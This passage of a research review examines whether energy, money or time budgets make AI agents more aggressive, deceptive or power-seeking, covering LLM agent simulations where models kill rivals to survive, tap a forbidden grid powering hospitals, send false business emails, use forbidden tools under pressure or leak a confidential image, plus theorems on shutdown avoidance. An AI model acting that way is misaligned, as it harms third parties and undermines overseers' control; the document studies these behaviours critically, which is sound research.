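| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

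High planning doubled the captures of a predator with long vision but did not help one with short vision, perhaps because a predator that keeps losing sight of its prey has little to base a plan on. With short vision, captures fell from 42 to 40, a difference too small to show that planning did harm.

Similarly, planning helped predators of average speed most and made little difference to very slow or very fast ones. Pratt and colleagues suggest that very fast predators can catch their prey without planning, while very slow ones can't catch it however well they plan.

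They then compared the designs after deducting the energy used by better vision and more planning. When better vision used a lot of energy, the best design had short vision and also planned less. The table shows how this can happen even if planning uses no energy. Suppose each step up in vision uses as much energy as $v$ captures provide. The long-sighted predator with high planning nets $132 - 2v$, and the short-sighted one with low planning nets 42. Once $v$ exceeds 45, short vision is better, and more planning doesn't help a short-sighted predator.

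Pratt and colleagues applied these energy costs only after training, to compare the finished predators, so the results do not show how an agent would adapt to an energy budget while learning. The predators differed in how much their training rewarded patience, but they all had networks of the same size and chose each move in the same way, so "planning" did not involve more computation.

In a further test, the researchers shortened the vision of predators that had trained with long vision. These predators still benefited from high planning, although planning had been useless to predators trained with short vision. A limit can therefore have a different effect depending on whether the agent has it during training or only afterwards, which is a good reason to test agents under budgets they did not train with.

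These predators could score only by attacking, so the number of captures measures their skill rather than their willingness to cooperate. Poor vision might still make agents less aggressive if it makes foresight less useful, since more patient agents fired more often in the Gathering game. Varying vision and the discount factor together in Gathering would test this.

### From ideal machines to trained policies

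These memory models assume that players already know which machine is best. Halpern and Pass state that they do not penalize players for the work of finding it, and Rubinstein also leaves out the effort of working out good rules. A trained agent's policy has to be found through training, which may take far more computation than using the policy afterwards.

Counting to a million takes only 20 bits, so a physical limit on memory would hardly ever stop a modern agent from recognising the last round. The agent might still not learn to count the rounds, though. In the ten-round game, betraying in the last round adds 1 point to a total of 30, while betraying one round earlier loses a point, so an agent could take a long time to learn the right timing. Two agents might then cooperate for most of their training and stop once one of them learned to count. A memory cap too small for counting would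 have kept them cooperating throughout.

Training can also get around a limit on thinking time. Mor and Rosenschein note that their result fails if players can write down a strategy for every possible game length beforehand. An agent that has trained on thousands of ten-round games has done much the same thing, so its network may take no longer to defect in round 10 than to cooperate in round 9.

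Larger networks fought more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, so the effect of capacity on cooperation depends on the game. The memory results suggest a similar dependence, since an agent needs some memory to retaliate and more to time a betrayal. But the memory results concern which pairs of strategies are stable, and learners may never reach a cooperative pair. Always defecting is the simplest stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent that starts by acting at random will usually find it first, because defecting earns more against any fixed chance of cooperation.

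A visible clock causes a particular problem for experiments. The display that lets an agent manage a limited budget also removes the need to count rounds. Halpern and Pass suggest using a counter to test whether people cooperate because remembering the round is an effort, and note that competitive swimmers rely on lap counters. The test would be easy to run on trained agents. If they cooperate without a counter and defect in the last round with one, the difficulty of counting was protecting cooperation. Training both groups for much longer would then show whether the agents without a counter eventually learn to keep count themselves. (Language-model agents, which often pay for each word of reasoning, face a more direct price on working out when to betray a partner.)

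## What do language-model agents do when energy, money or time runs short?

The robots and game-playing agents described so far learned their strategies by trial and error. An agent built on a language model usually enters an experiment already trained, mostly on human writing. Researchers describe a situation to it in a prompt and record what it does. Its network doesn't change during the run, so if it attacks when its energy runs low, it didn't learn to do so from that shortage. With few exceptions, these experiments show the dispositions models already have rather than what they would learn from training under a budget.

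### Killing and stealing to keep running

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. Agents died when their energy ran out, and each piece of food gave them 50 units. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. Killing used none of the attacker's own energy. The prompt contained these rules but no goal.

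In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials.

An agent trained with a reward for every step it survives should learn to attack here, because killing uses no energy and taking the rival's 20 units would roughly double the agent's remaining time. Five prompted models never attacked, so a prompted model can behave very differently from how we would expect an agent trained to survive to behave.

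The test had no version with plentiful food, so it can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in larger populations that had food.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone, with a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o went ahead in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as putting survival before the task, but an agent that expects to die on the way may also hold back because it thinks it can't deliver the treasure. The models that always went ahead got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, so they probably did die on the way. A better test would have the agent die only after finishing the task.

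*Survival at Any Cost?* varies the supply of energy. Four copies of the same model have to stay powered for 13 turns, which takes about 12.5 units each. They can draw from a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which gives 10 units at a time but takes power from hospitals and homes. In the scarcest of the three conditions, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds 10, just enough for all four to survive if each takes 2.5. In the other two, each agent starts with 15 units and 30 units respectively, enough to survive without taking anything.

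The table gives the average number of times the four agents together tapped the grid, over ten runs per condition.

| Model | 30 units each | 15 units each | 10 units each | Agents surviving with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
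| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |

Energy scarcity increased harmful behaviour in the models that behaved worst, but most of their harmful behaviour also occurred without it. Averaged over the eleven models, agents tapped the grid 11.2 times per run when they had more than twice the energy they needed, and 14.4 times when they had too little. Behaviour depended far more on the model than on the energy supply, which made no significant difference for six of the eleven.

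The models that rarely drew power from the grid lost about half their agents under scarcity, although equal shares of the battery would have kept all of them running. Agents hardly ever gave each other energy, even when they refused to harm humans by using the grid.

Two features of the prompt complicate the comparison. It told agents that their primary goal was to survive, so a model that tapped the grid was partly following instructions. It also displayed a crisis warning whenever an agent's power fell below 5 units. An agent that took no extra power would see this warning after six turns if it started with 10 units, and never if it started with 30. The scarce condition therefore changed both the agents' power supply and the prompt they read. Rerunning the experiment without the warning would separate the two effects.

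### When every word uses energy

A language model "thinks" by generating text in small pieces called tokens. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents spend energy on every token and shut down when they had none left. A model of size $S$, in billions of parameters, that generates $T$ tokens uses

$$0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

units of energy. A thousand tokens use 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9.

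Five small models ran for 30 rounds. In each round they recommended actions to one another, then each chose to answer a question for energy, donate energy or do nothing. Easy, medium and hard questions were worth 200, 500 and 800 units, and agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total in the cooperative version.

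Hansen and colleagues then cut the number of questions per round from 12 to 6. The table gives the number of rounds each agent stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Competitive, 12 questions | Competitive, 6 questions | Cooperative, 12 questions | Cooperative, 6 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
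| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Halving the number of questions reduced how long Qwen3-8B survived but had almost no effect on the three smallest models. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the shorter list of questions made choosing easier, since agents used about 17 fewer units of energy per round on average.

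The cut did little harm for a simpler reason: each agent could attempt only one question per round, so six questions were still enough for five agents. Only the hard questions, which paid the most, became scarce, falling from four to two. A cut to three questions would test real scarcity, with fewer questions than agents.

In a further experiment, an agent could sabotage a question, spending 10 units and its turn to make the question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only in the competitive version. With 12 questions available, sabotage gained an agent nothing and used up a turn in which it could have earned. Agents in the Gathering game also left each other alone when apples were plentiful, so the rarity of sabotage here is weak evidence of a peaceful disposition.

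Competition affected how agents used their recommendations. They more often steered several rivals towards the same question, which would split the reward. Some asked for donations, although every agent's goal was to maximise its own energy. A recommendation could hurt a rival without taking up the agent's turn.

The cooperative agents sometimes depleted their own energy to help the group. Gemma4-E4B donated on 29% of its turns and shut down at least once in 40% of runs, whereas it never shut down in the competitive version. Most donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned.

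Discussion used up some of the agents' token budget. When Hansen and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-8B stayed active for 27.2 rounds in the competitive version instead of 14.0, but the number of times agents chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run. Agents with a token budget must therefore weigh the energy they use to coordinate against the reward they lose by interfering with each other.

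Agents also chose questions more cautiously when they could see their earlier results from the same run. Competing agents picked hard questions 38% of the time with that record and 57% of the time without it. This is the closest these prompted agents came to learning from a budget.

### Short of stock, short of money

The best evidence on deception comes from a business simulation with stronger models. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending machines. Thirteen models took part in 20 runs, each lasting a simulated year. Every agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and went out of business after ten days in a row without paying. Agents were instructed to run the business profitably, and the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

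A language-model judge labelled emails as misaligned if they contained a threat, a price-fixing proposal, manipulation or a false claim. Separate code checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this measure, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and every run had some.

Emails were more likely to be misaligned when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run (odds ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). For an agent that normally misbehaves in 12% of its emails, this would mean an increase to about 18%.

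The strength of this evidence depends on which emails are counted as misaligned. With judges from two other model families, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and both intervals included 1, which would mean no association. For emails on which all three judges agreed, it was 1.10, with an interval of 0.71 to 1.70. But the association remained significant when two of the three judges had to agree, and when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself at other times. Low stock is probably associated with somewhat more misaligned messages, but the effect could be close to zero.

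Nobody varied the stock experimentally, so something else may explain the link between low stock and false claims. An agent that is running out has more reason to write about deliveries and payments, and 85% of the false claims concerned past payments or transfers of goods. It might make more false claims simply because it makes more claims about these subjects.

Many of the false claims may also have been mistakes. For 131 emails with false claims, the judge found no stated intent to deceive, although only a summary of the reasoning was available. However, the sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had looked at those records within the past day. A deceptive strategy has to gain something by misleading a rival, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the false claims benefited the sender.

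Falling revenue had no detectable link with misaligned messages, but the test used only 196 emails and its interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45. A rival's behaviour predicted misaligned messages better than low stock did. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if any of the last five emails from a rival was misaligned, and this result held in every check.

Misaligned messages became less common during the year, although game theory predicts more betrayal as the end of a contest approaches. The odds of a message being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them about a quarter as high after 12 months. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may test their rivals early and then settle into a routine.

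Agents can also use money to push others back in a queue. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and let them pay a fee for priority. Pairs of agents could end up speeding each other through the queue while the others waited. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to stop this kind of exploitation, which suggests that designers need to change the queue's rules as well as the prompt.

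### More agents than places

Agents can do harm under scarcity without attacking or deceiving anyone, by all trying to use the same resource at once. In the main experiment by Johnson, seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. They had no information about its capacity or the number of rivals. Their language models were tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and received only the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds.

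Each model predicted the next number in this list. Outside code used the prediction to calculate the probability $r$ that there would be room. The agent then tried with probability

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-r),$$

where $p$ is its disposition. An agent with $p = 1$ follows its model's prediction, while one with $p = 0$ does the opposite. "Learning" in this experiment changed $p$ and left the language model as it was.

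If there was room for every agent that tried, each of them gained a point and those that held back lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. Johnson has in mind devices that use battery power on every attempt, but the scoring deducted nothing for the attempt itself. The experiment therefore tests scarcity without an energy budget. Deducting points for each attempt would favour holding back and might make overload rarer.

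A mixture of models that could learn almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about 60% of the agents. When it had room for less than about half, the mixture overloaded it more often than simple agents that chose at random. With room for only one of seven agents, the most sophisticated group, which could also form factions, overloaded it 91.5% of the time.

Overload depends on how many agents act together. Identical agents that learn from the same history can all try for a place at once. Different models with different dispositions split into groups, typically three that follow their predictions, three that do the opposite and one in between. Three agents trying together are too many for one or two places but fit easily into four. The ratio of capacity to population therefore matters, and the crossover comes near one half.

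Johnson measures the swings in demand by adding up the squares of the group sizes. A single group of seven gives 49, the split into three, three and one gives 19, and seven agents acting independently would give 7. Mixed models are therefore less prone to large swings than identical ones that learn, but more prone to them than agents that decide independently.

The simple agents had an advantage, though. Johnson set their probability of trying to use the resource to its capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand equaled the capacity. With one place for seven agents, each tries one time in seven, and they overload the resource in only 26% of rounds. The other groups had no such constraint on their average demand. A fairer comparison would start every group with the same average demand.

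Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had only one place, agents that followed their predictions won 84% of the time. Since the resource was overloaded in more than nine rounds out of ten, most of these wins must have come from holding back, which earned agents points for correctly avoiding a crowd but didn't let them use the resource.

### Deadlines and a failing charger

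Researchers can also put an agent under pressure just by describing a shortage to it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models 979 tasks, each with a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The safe tool always returned an error. The models then got up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about one of six kinds of pressure, including lack of time, lack of resources, financial pressure and threats to their own survival. A run ended when the model used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

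All the highlighted models used the forbidden tool more under pressure than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score under pressure, at 79%. All six kinds of pressure had an effect, so the effect is not limited to shortages of time or resources.

The setup gives a model many chances to use the forbidden tool. If the chance were 5% after each message, the model would use the tool in 46% of tasks by the twelfth message. The messages also came from increasingly senior people, so a model may have been responding to their authority as well as to the deadline.

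Sehwag and colleagues measured whether a model breaks a rule when someone insists that time is short. The deadline existed only in the text, so it did not limit what the model could do. A hard budget, by contrast, stops an agent when it runs out. The negotiating agents described earlier had real time limits, and their main problem was keeping track of the time.

One experiment used a real battery. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) let language models control a small wheeled robot in an office. They ran the robot's battery low, made its charger appear broken, and offered to fix the charger if the model shared an image of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image.

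The low battery may not have caused this. Sharrock and colleagues note that the model might not have understood that the document was confidential, and the model said the screen looked like an email inbox. They do not report making the same request with a full battery or how often they tried it, so this is only an anecdote. Repeating the request at several charge levels, with a document the model has shown it can read, would test whether a low battery changes the response.

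### Shortage, wording or suspicion of a test?

A language model responds to a description of scarcity, and the wording can matter more than the amounts described. Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to their prompt, telling agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. If there were six trials per condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the effect needs to be tested with more trials.

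Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game because its original aggression reflected a real survival instinct. Role-play explains this at least as well. The original prompt mentions dying and killing and asks agents for their "thoughts and feelings", which invites the kind of survival story common in human writing. Mentioning a game may prompt a different kind of story. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder words made little difference in early trials, but the agents could still die in those trials.

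In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the forbidden grid 36.0 times per run when power was scarce. Giving agents three times as much power reduced this to 24.7. Leaving power scarce but adding a few lines to the prompt, including one saying they would feel guilty afterwards, reduced it to 8.5. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the same lines reduced it only from 31.3 to 20.8, but telling that model after each offence that it felt guilty reduced it to 6.9.

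A tool's name can also affect whether a model uses it. In PropensityBench, o4-mini's score rose from 16% to 59% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description and the warning against it stayed the same. A model that avoids a tool because its name sounds dangerous may behave well in one simulation of scarcity and badly in another where the name sounds harmless.

Models that suspect a test could skew the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test of its ethics may behave better than it otherwise would, but if it concludes that the hospitals aren't real, it may treat taking their power as harmless. The vending simulation is less prone to this problem because its agents had a year of ordinary business to run and no obvious moral choice to make, though they might still guess that their rivals and customers were simulated.

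Researchers could separate these explanations by varying both the supplies and the wording of the prompt in one experiment. One version would describe death and hunger, another a game, and a third a session that closes when an account balance reaches zero. If agents in all three versions attack more when supplies are short, the shortage itself matters. If they do so only when the prompt mentions death, the wording is the more likely cause.

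### Training models to compete

Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for audiences. The training made the models' output more successful but also more deceptive. Their experiment is closer to self-play than any of the prompted simulations, because the training could change the models' dispositions.

The result concerns competition rather than budgets, and adding a cap on tokens to such training could lead to more deception or less. A tight cap would favour deception if a false claim takes fewer words than an honest argument, but would make it harder if deceiving a rival takes many messages or a lot of planning. To find out, researchers would need to train one group of models with the cap and another without it, then give both groups the same number of tokens and count their false claims.

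## Do resource budgets weaken the argument that AI agents will seek power?

Whether a resource budget weakens the argument that capable AI agents will seek power depends mainly on whether the agent can change the budget. In most competitive training, agents cannot. The sumo wrestlers could not lengthen a bout, and AlphaStar could not raise its cap on actions. But the argument is about agents in the wider world, which may be able to get more energy, money or computing time.

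### Why more resources help with almost any goal

AI systems with harmless goals can still have reasons to do harm, as Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More money and computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from others. Omohundro expects such "drives" in any advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

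Scarcity seems to strengthen the argument. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. A budget limits these, and an extra unit of energy usually helps an agent more when it has little energy.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate goals improve the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies two further premises needed to establish a catastrophe. The first is that designers cannot be confident, before they release an agent, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power is a danger to humanity. A resource budget could weaken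 the argument by giving an agent less reason to seek power or less ability to get it.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, can see which state it is in, and follows the best policy for its reward function. They ask how many reward functions make a given action the best one.

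Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left route leads to one room and the right route leads to three, and the robot stays for good in whichever room it enters. If we draw each room's reward at random from the same distribution, the best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so going right is best under three quarters of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues reach such results without assuming that rewards are random. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. With one room on the left and three on the right, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward on the right. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for any starting set of rewards, it is the better choice in at least half of the arrangements where it and the alternative differ in value. The proof requires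 the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, as three rooms contain a copy of one room.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward an agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, with discount factor $\gamma$, then

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

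where the average runs over reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the starting state because the agent has no control over it. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a very patient robot, power is simply the average reward of the best room within reach. That is 1/2 for one room, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for all four.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so it offers few options. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

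Turner and colleagues note that real agents rarely see everything or act optimally, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. Their paper does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at others' expense, but they do not yet know when seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

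### A small battery and a free charger

If the robot at the fork has a battery too small to reach any of the three rooms on the right, it will stop in the corridor if it goes that way. Each side then has only one possible outcome. If the reward for stopping in the corridor is set at random in the same way as the reward for a room, only half of reward functions favour going right.

If the fork also has a free charger that stores enough energy to reach the three rooms, the robot has five possible outcomes, three of which require it to charge first. Three fifths of reward functions therefore require charging. This share rises to three quarters if stopping in the corridor earns nothing and every room earns something, because stopping is then never the best choice.

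| Situation | Stopping in the corridor rewarded like a room | Stopping in the corridor earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ample battery: share that favours going right | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Small battery, no charger: share that favours going right | 1/2 | 0 |
| Small battery, free charger: share that requires charging first | 3/5 | 3/4 |

A small battery that the robot can't recharge removes options and lowers the robot's power at the fork from 4/5 to 2/3, even if stopping in the corridor is as rewarding as reaching a room. But if the robot can recharge, a small battery gives it a new intermediate goal, because most reward functions then require a visit to the charger, while none did with an ample battery.

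A price for charging reduces this effect gradually. Suppose that room rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stopping in the corridor earns nothing, and charging deducts $c$. The share of reward functions that favour charging is

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

This is about 50% when $c = 0.25$ and 27% when $c = 0.5$. It reaches zero only when the deduction equals the largest possible reward.

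Whether a budget is alterable depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its hardware. A robot's battery is a fixed limit unless there is a charger nearby. The budget is also alterable if an operator can grant more energy on request, and the operator's decision then matters to the agent's goal.

### When is extra energy worth having?

Having more options does not always help. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one move gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The first move keeps more outcomes available but is a detour for agents whose favourite outcome is easy to reach without it. Going to a charger is a similar detour for a robot that already has enough energy to finish its task.

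A small fixed budget can also make self-improvement a waste of energy. Omohundro argues that agents will want to become more efficient because they spend resources on an improvement once and benefit from it for the rest of their lives. Suppose a robot uses 10 units of energy to deliver a parcel, and could spend 20 units planning a route that saves 1 unit per parcel. With 1,000 units in total, planning raises its deliveries from 100 to 108. With 100 units, it lowers them from 10 to 8. The break-even point is 200 units. This is also why planning in the predator experiments did not always recover the energy it used. If the robot could recharge indefinitely, even a small improvement would eventually save more energy than it took to make.

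Uncertainty gives agents a reason to keep spare energy. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose a delivery robot normally needs 10 units of energy per trip, but one trip in ten takes 15. If it sets out with 10 units, it fails a tenth of the time, and 5 more units would prevent those failures. If storing the extra energy has no drawback, the robot should carry it even though it will seldom use it.

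Omohundro gives another reason to gather resources early, to prevent others from using them. An agent would gain nothing by saving an allowance that expires, as with AlphaStar's five-second cap. But the agent would also have a reason to use up its allowance before it expires, so it may waste resources instead of hoarding them.

Training could also lead agents to seek a resource for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent trained with limited battery power might similarly learn to treat stored energy as a goal and keep collecting it after the shortage ended. Researchers could test this by giving such agents more energy than they could ever use and checking whether they still went out of their way to charge.

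### Taking resources from others

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a budget is part of what makes taking resources worthwhile. The paper models the world as separate regions, and the resources an agent puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions yield more resources than they use, as when solar panels supply more energy than it took to build them.

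Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region. Suppose it can take resources from that region without any lasting loss, and those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds anything it could lose there.

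They illustrate this with a world made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, which is enough to change another bit from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside a region that it doesn't care about. If there are ten 0s outside and ten bits in that region, it burns all ten bits to change the 0s. An agent that needed only three 1s would have to burn only three bits. Its goal would give it no reason either to burn or to spare the other seven.

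This model also lets agents trade. Agents cooperate as long as that gains them more than taking what they need by force. Suppose trade gains an agent 6 units of energy, while a fight uses 3 units and wins 10, for a net gain of 7. An agent with only 2 units left cannot fight, so it should trade. But if it can save energy, it may trade now and attack once it has 3 units. A survival requirement could make it fight even when trade gains more on average, as in the Hawk-Dove game when half the food was too little to live on.

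The model gives the agent almost complete knowledge of its world and doesn't represent rivals in much detail. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents in a 31-cell maze. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI that learns much faster. They gave the agents unrelated reward functions, trained the human agent first, and then trained the AI agent against the human agent's fixed policies. For each pair of positions, they calculated each agent's expected reward, averaged over many reward functions.

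Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo then added a physical limit by barring the agents from occupying the same cell. Each agent now had fewer places to go when the other was next to it, so both did better by keeping apart. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents but did not end it.

Among far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The AI agent's best positions let it trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Neither agent could change the rule, but the AI agent could use it against the human agent. A shared charger could work the same way, since a robot could block it and leave its rival with only the options a small battery allows. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal, and their agents used no energy, so a test with batteries and a charger would be useful.

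### What training changes

Training doesn't pick an agent's goal from all possible goals, and trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the second problem by showing that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. Their way of making decisions only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one set of options to another.

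*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the first problem by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would have behaved the same as one that learned to reach the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

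Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or continue. It can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for a state it can revisit many times. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these revisitable states makes continuing better. The new goal fits the training equally well, because neither state appeared in it.

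If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ goals favour continuing for every goal that favours shutdown. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is then at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 75% for three states and 90% for nine. A state counts only if the agent is patient enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than one. A room that takes 50 steps to reach, where the agent can then stay for good, is worth about 61 visits at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.06 at 0.9.

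Krakovna and Kramar don't discuss what this proof implies for agents that run on batteries. If every step drains a battery that the agent can't recharge, and the remaining charge is part of the state, the agent can never return to an earlier state. If an empty battery also ends the episode, $n$ is zero and the theorem no longer predicts that the agent will avoid shutdown. With a charger, the agent can return to earlier states, so the prediction can apply again.

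The agent might still avoid shutdown with a fixed battery. Suppose it can either collect two more rewards before the battery runs out or shut down and collect one, and all three rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Continuing then earns more under five out of six reward functions. This result assumes that rewards are never negative, as Krakovna and Kramar also do. If rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead, continuing earns more under only half of reward functions. A deduction for every step can make stopping the better choice, as it did for the robot that learned to end its episode early.

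### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Some philosophers doubt that we can learn much about real agents from such counts. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. The 2026 paper separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

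Language-model agents provide some evidence for this distinction. In the simulation with the forbidden power grid, extra energy would have kept any agent running, but some models took it often and others almost never did. Knowing that energy was useful would not have been enough to predict which models would take it.

Thorstad also argues that an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown are not in themselves reasons to disempower people, since it could keep itself running in order to help them. Thorstad reports a related point from Gallow, that disempowering humans may reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with.

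Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour.

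The charger example has the same weakness. Instead of stopping completely, the robot in the corridor might enter one of 96 standby modes, each with its own reward. There would then be 100 possible outcomes, only three of which require charging. The share of reward functions that require it would fall from 60% to 3%, though nothing important about the robot would have changed. We can therefore learn little about any real robot from the exact fractions, but a robot whose task lies beyond its range still needs the charger.

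Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not show which values it could easily have ended up with. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, their upbringing made that preference far more likely than the opposite one, and training may do the same for an AI agent. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by ruling out goals that conflict with training, but they still treat all the remaining goals as equally likely, which they list as an assumption for future work to examine.

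Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, while Tarsney allows any ranking of final outcomes. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. If one charger gives a robot access to two rooms and another gives it access to two different rooms, we can't predict which charger it will choose just from the fact that power is generally useful.

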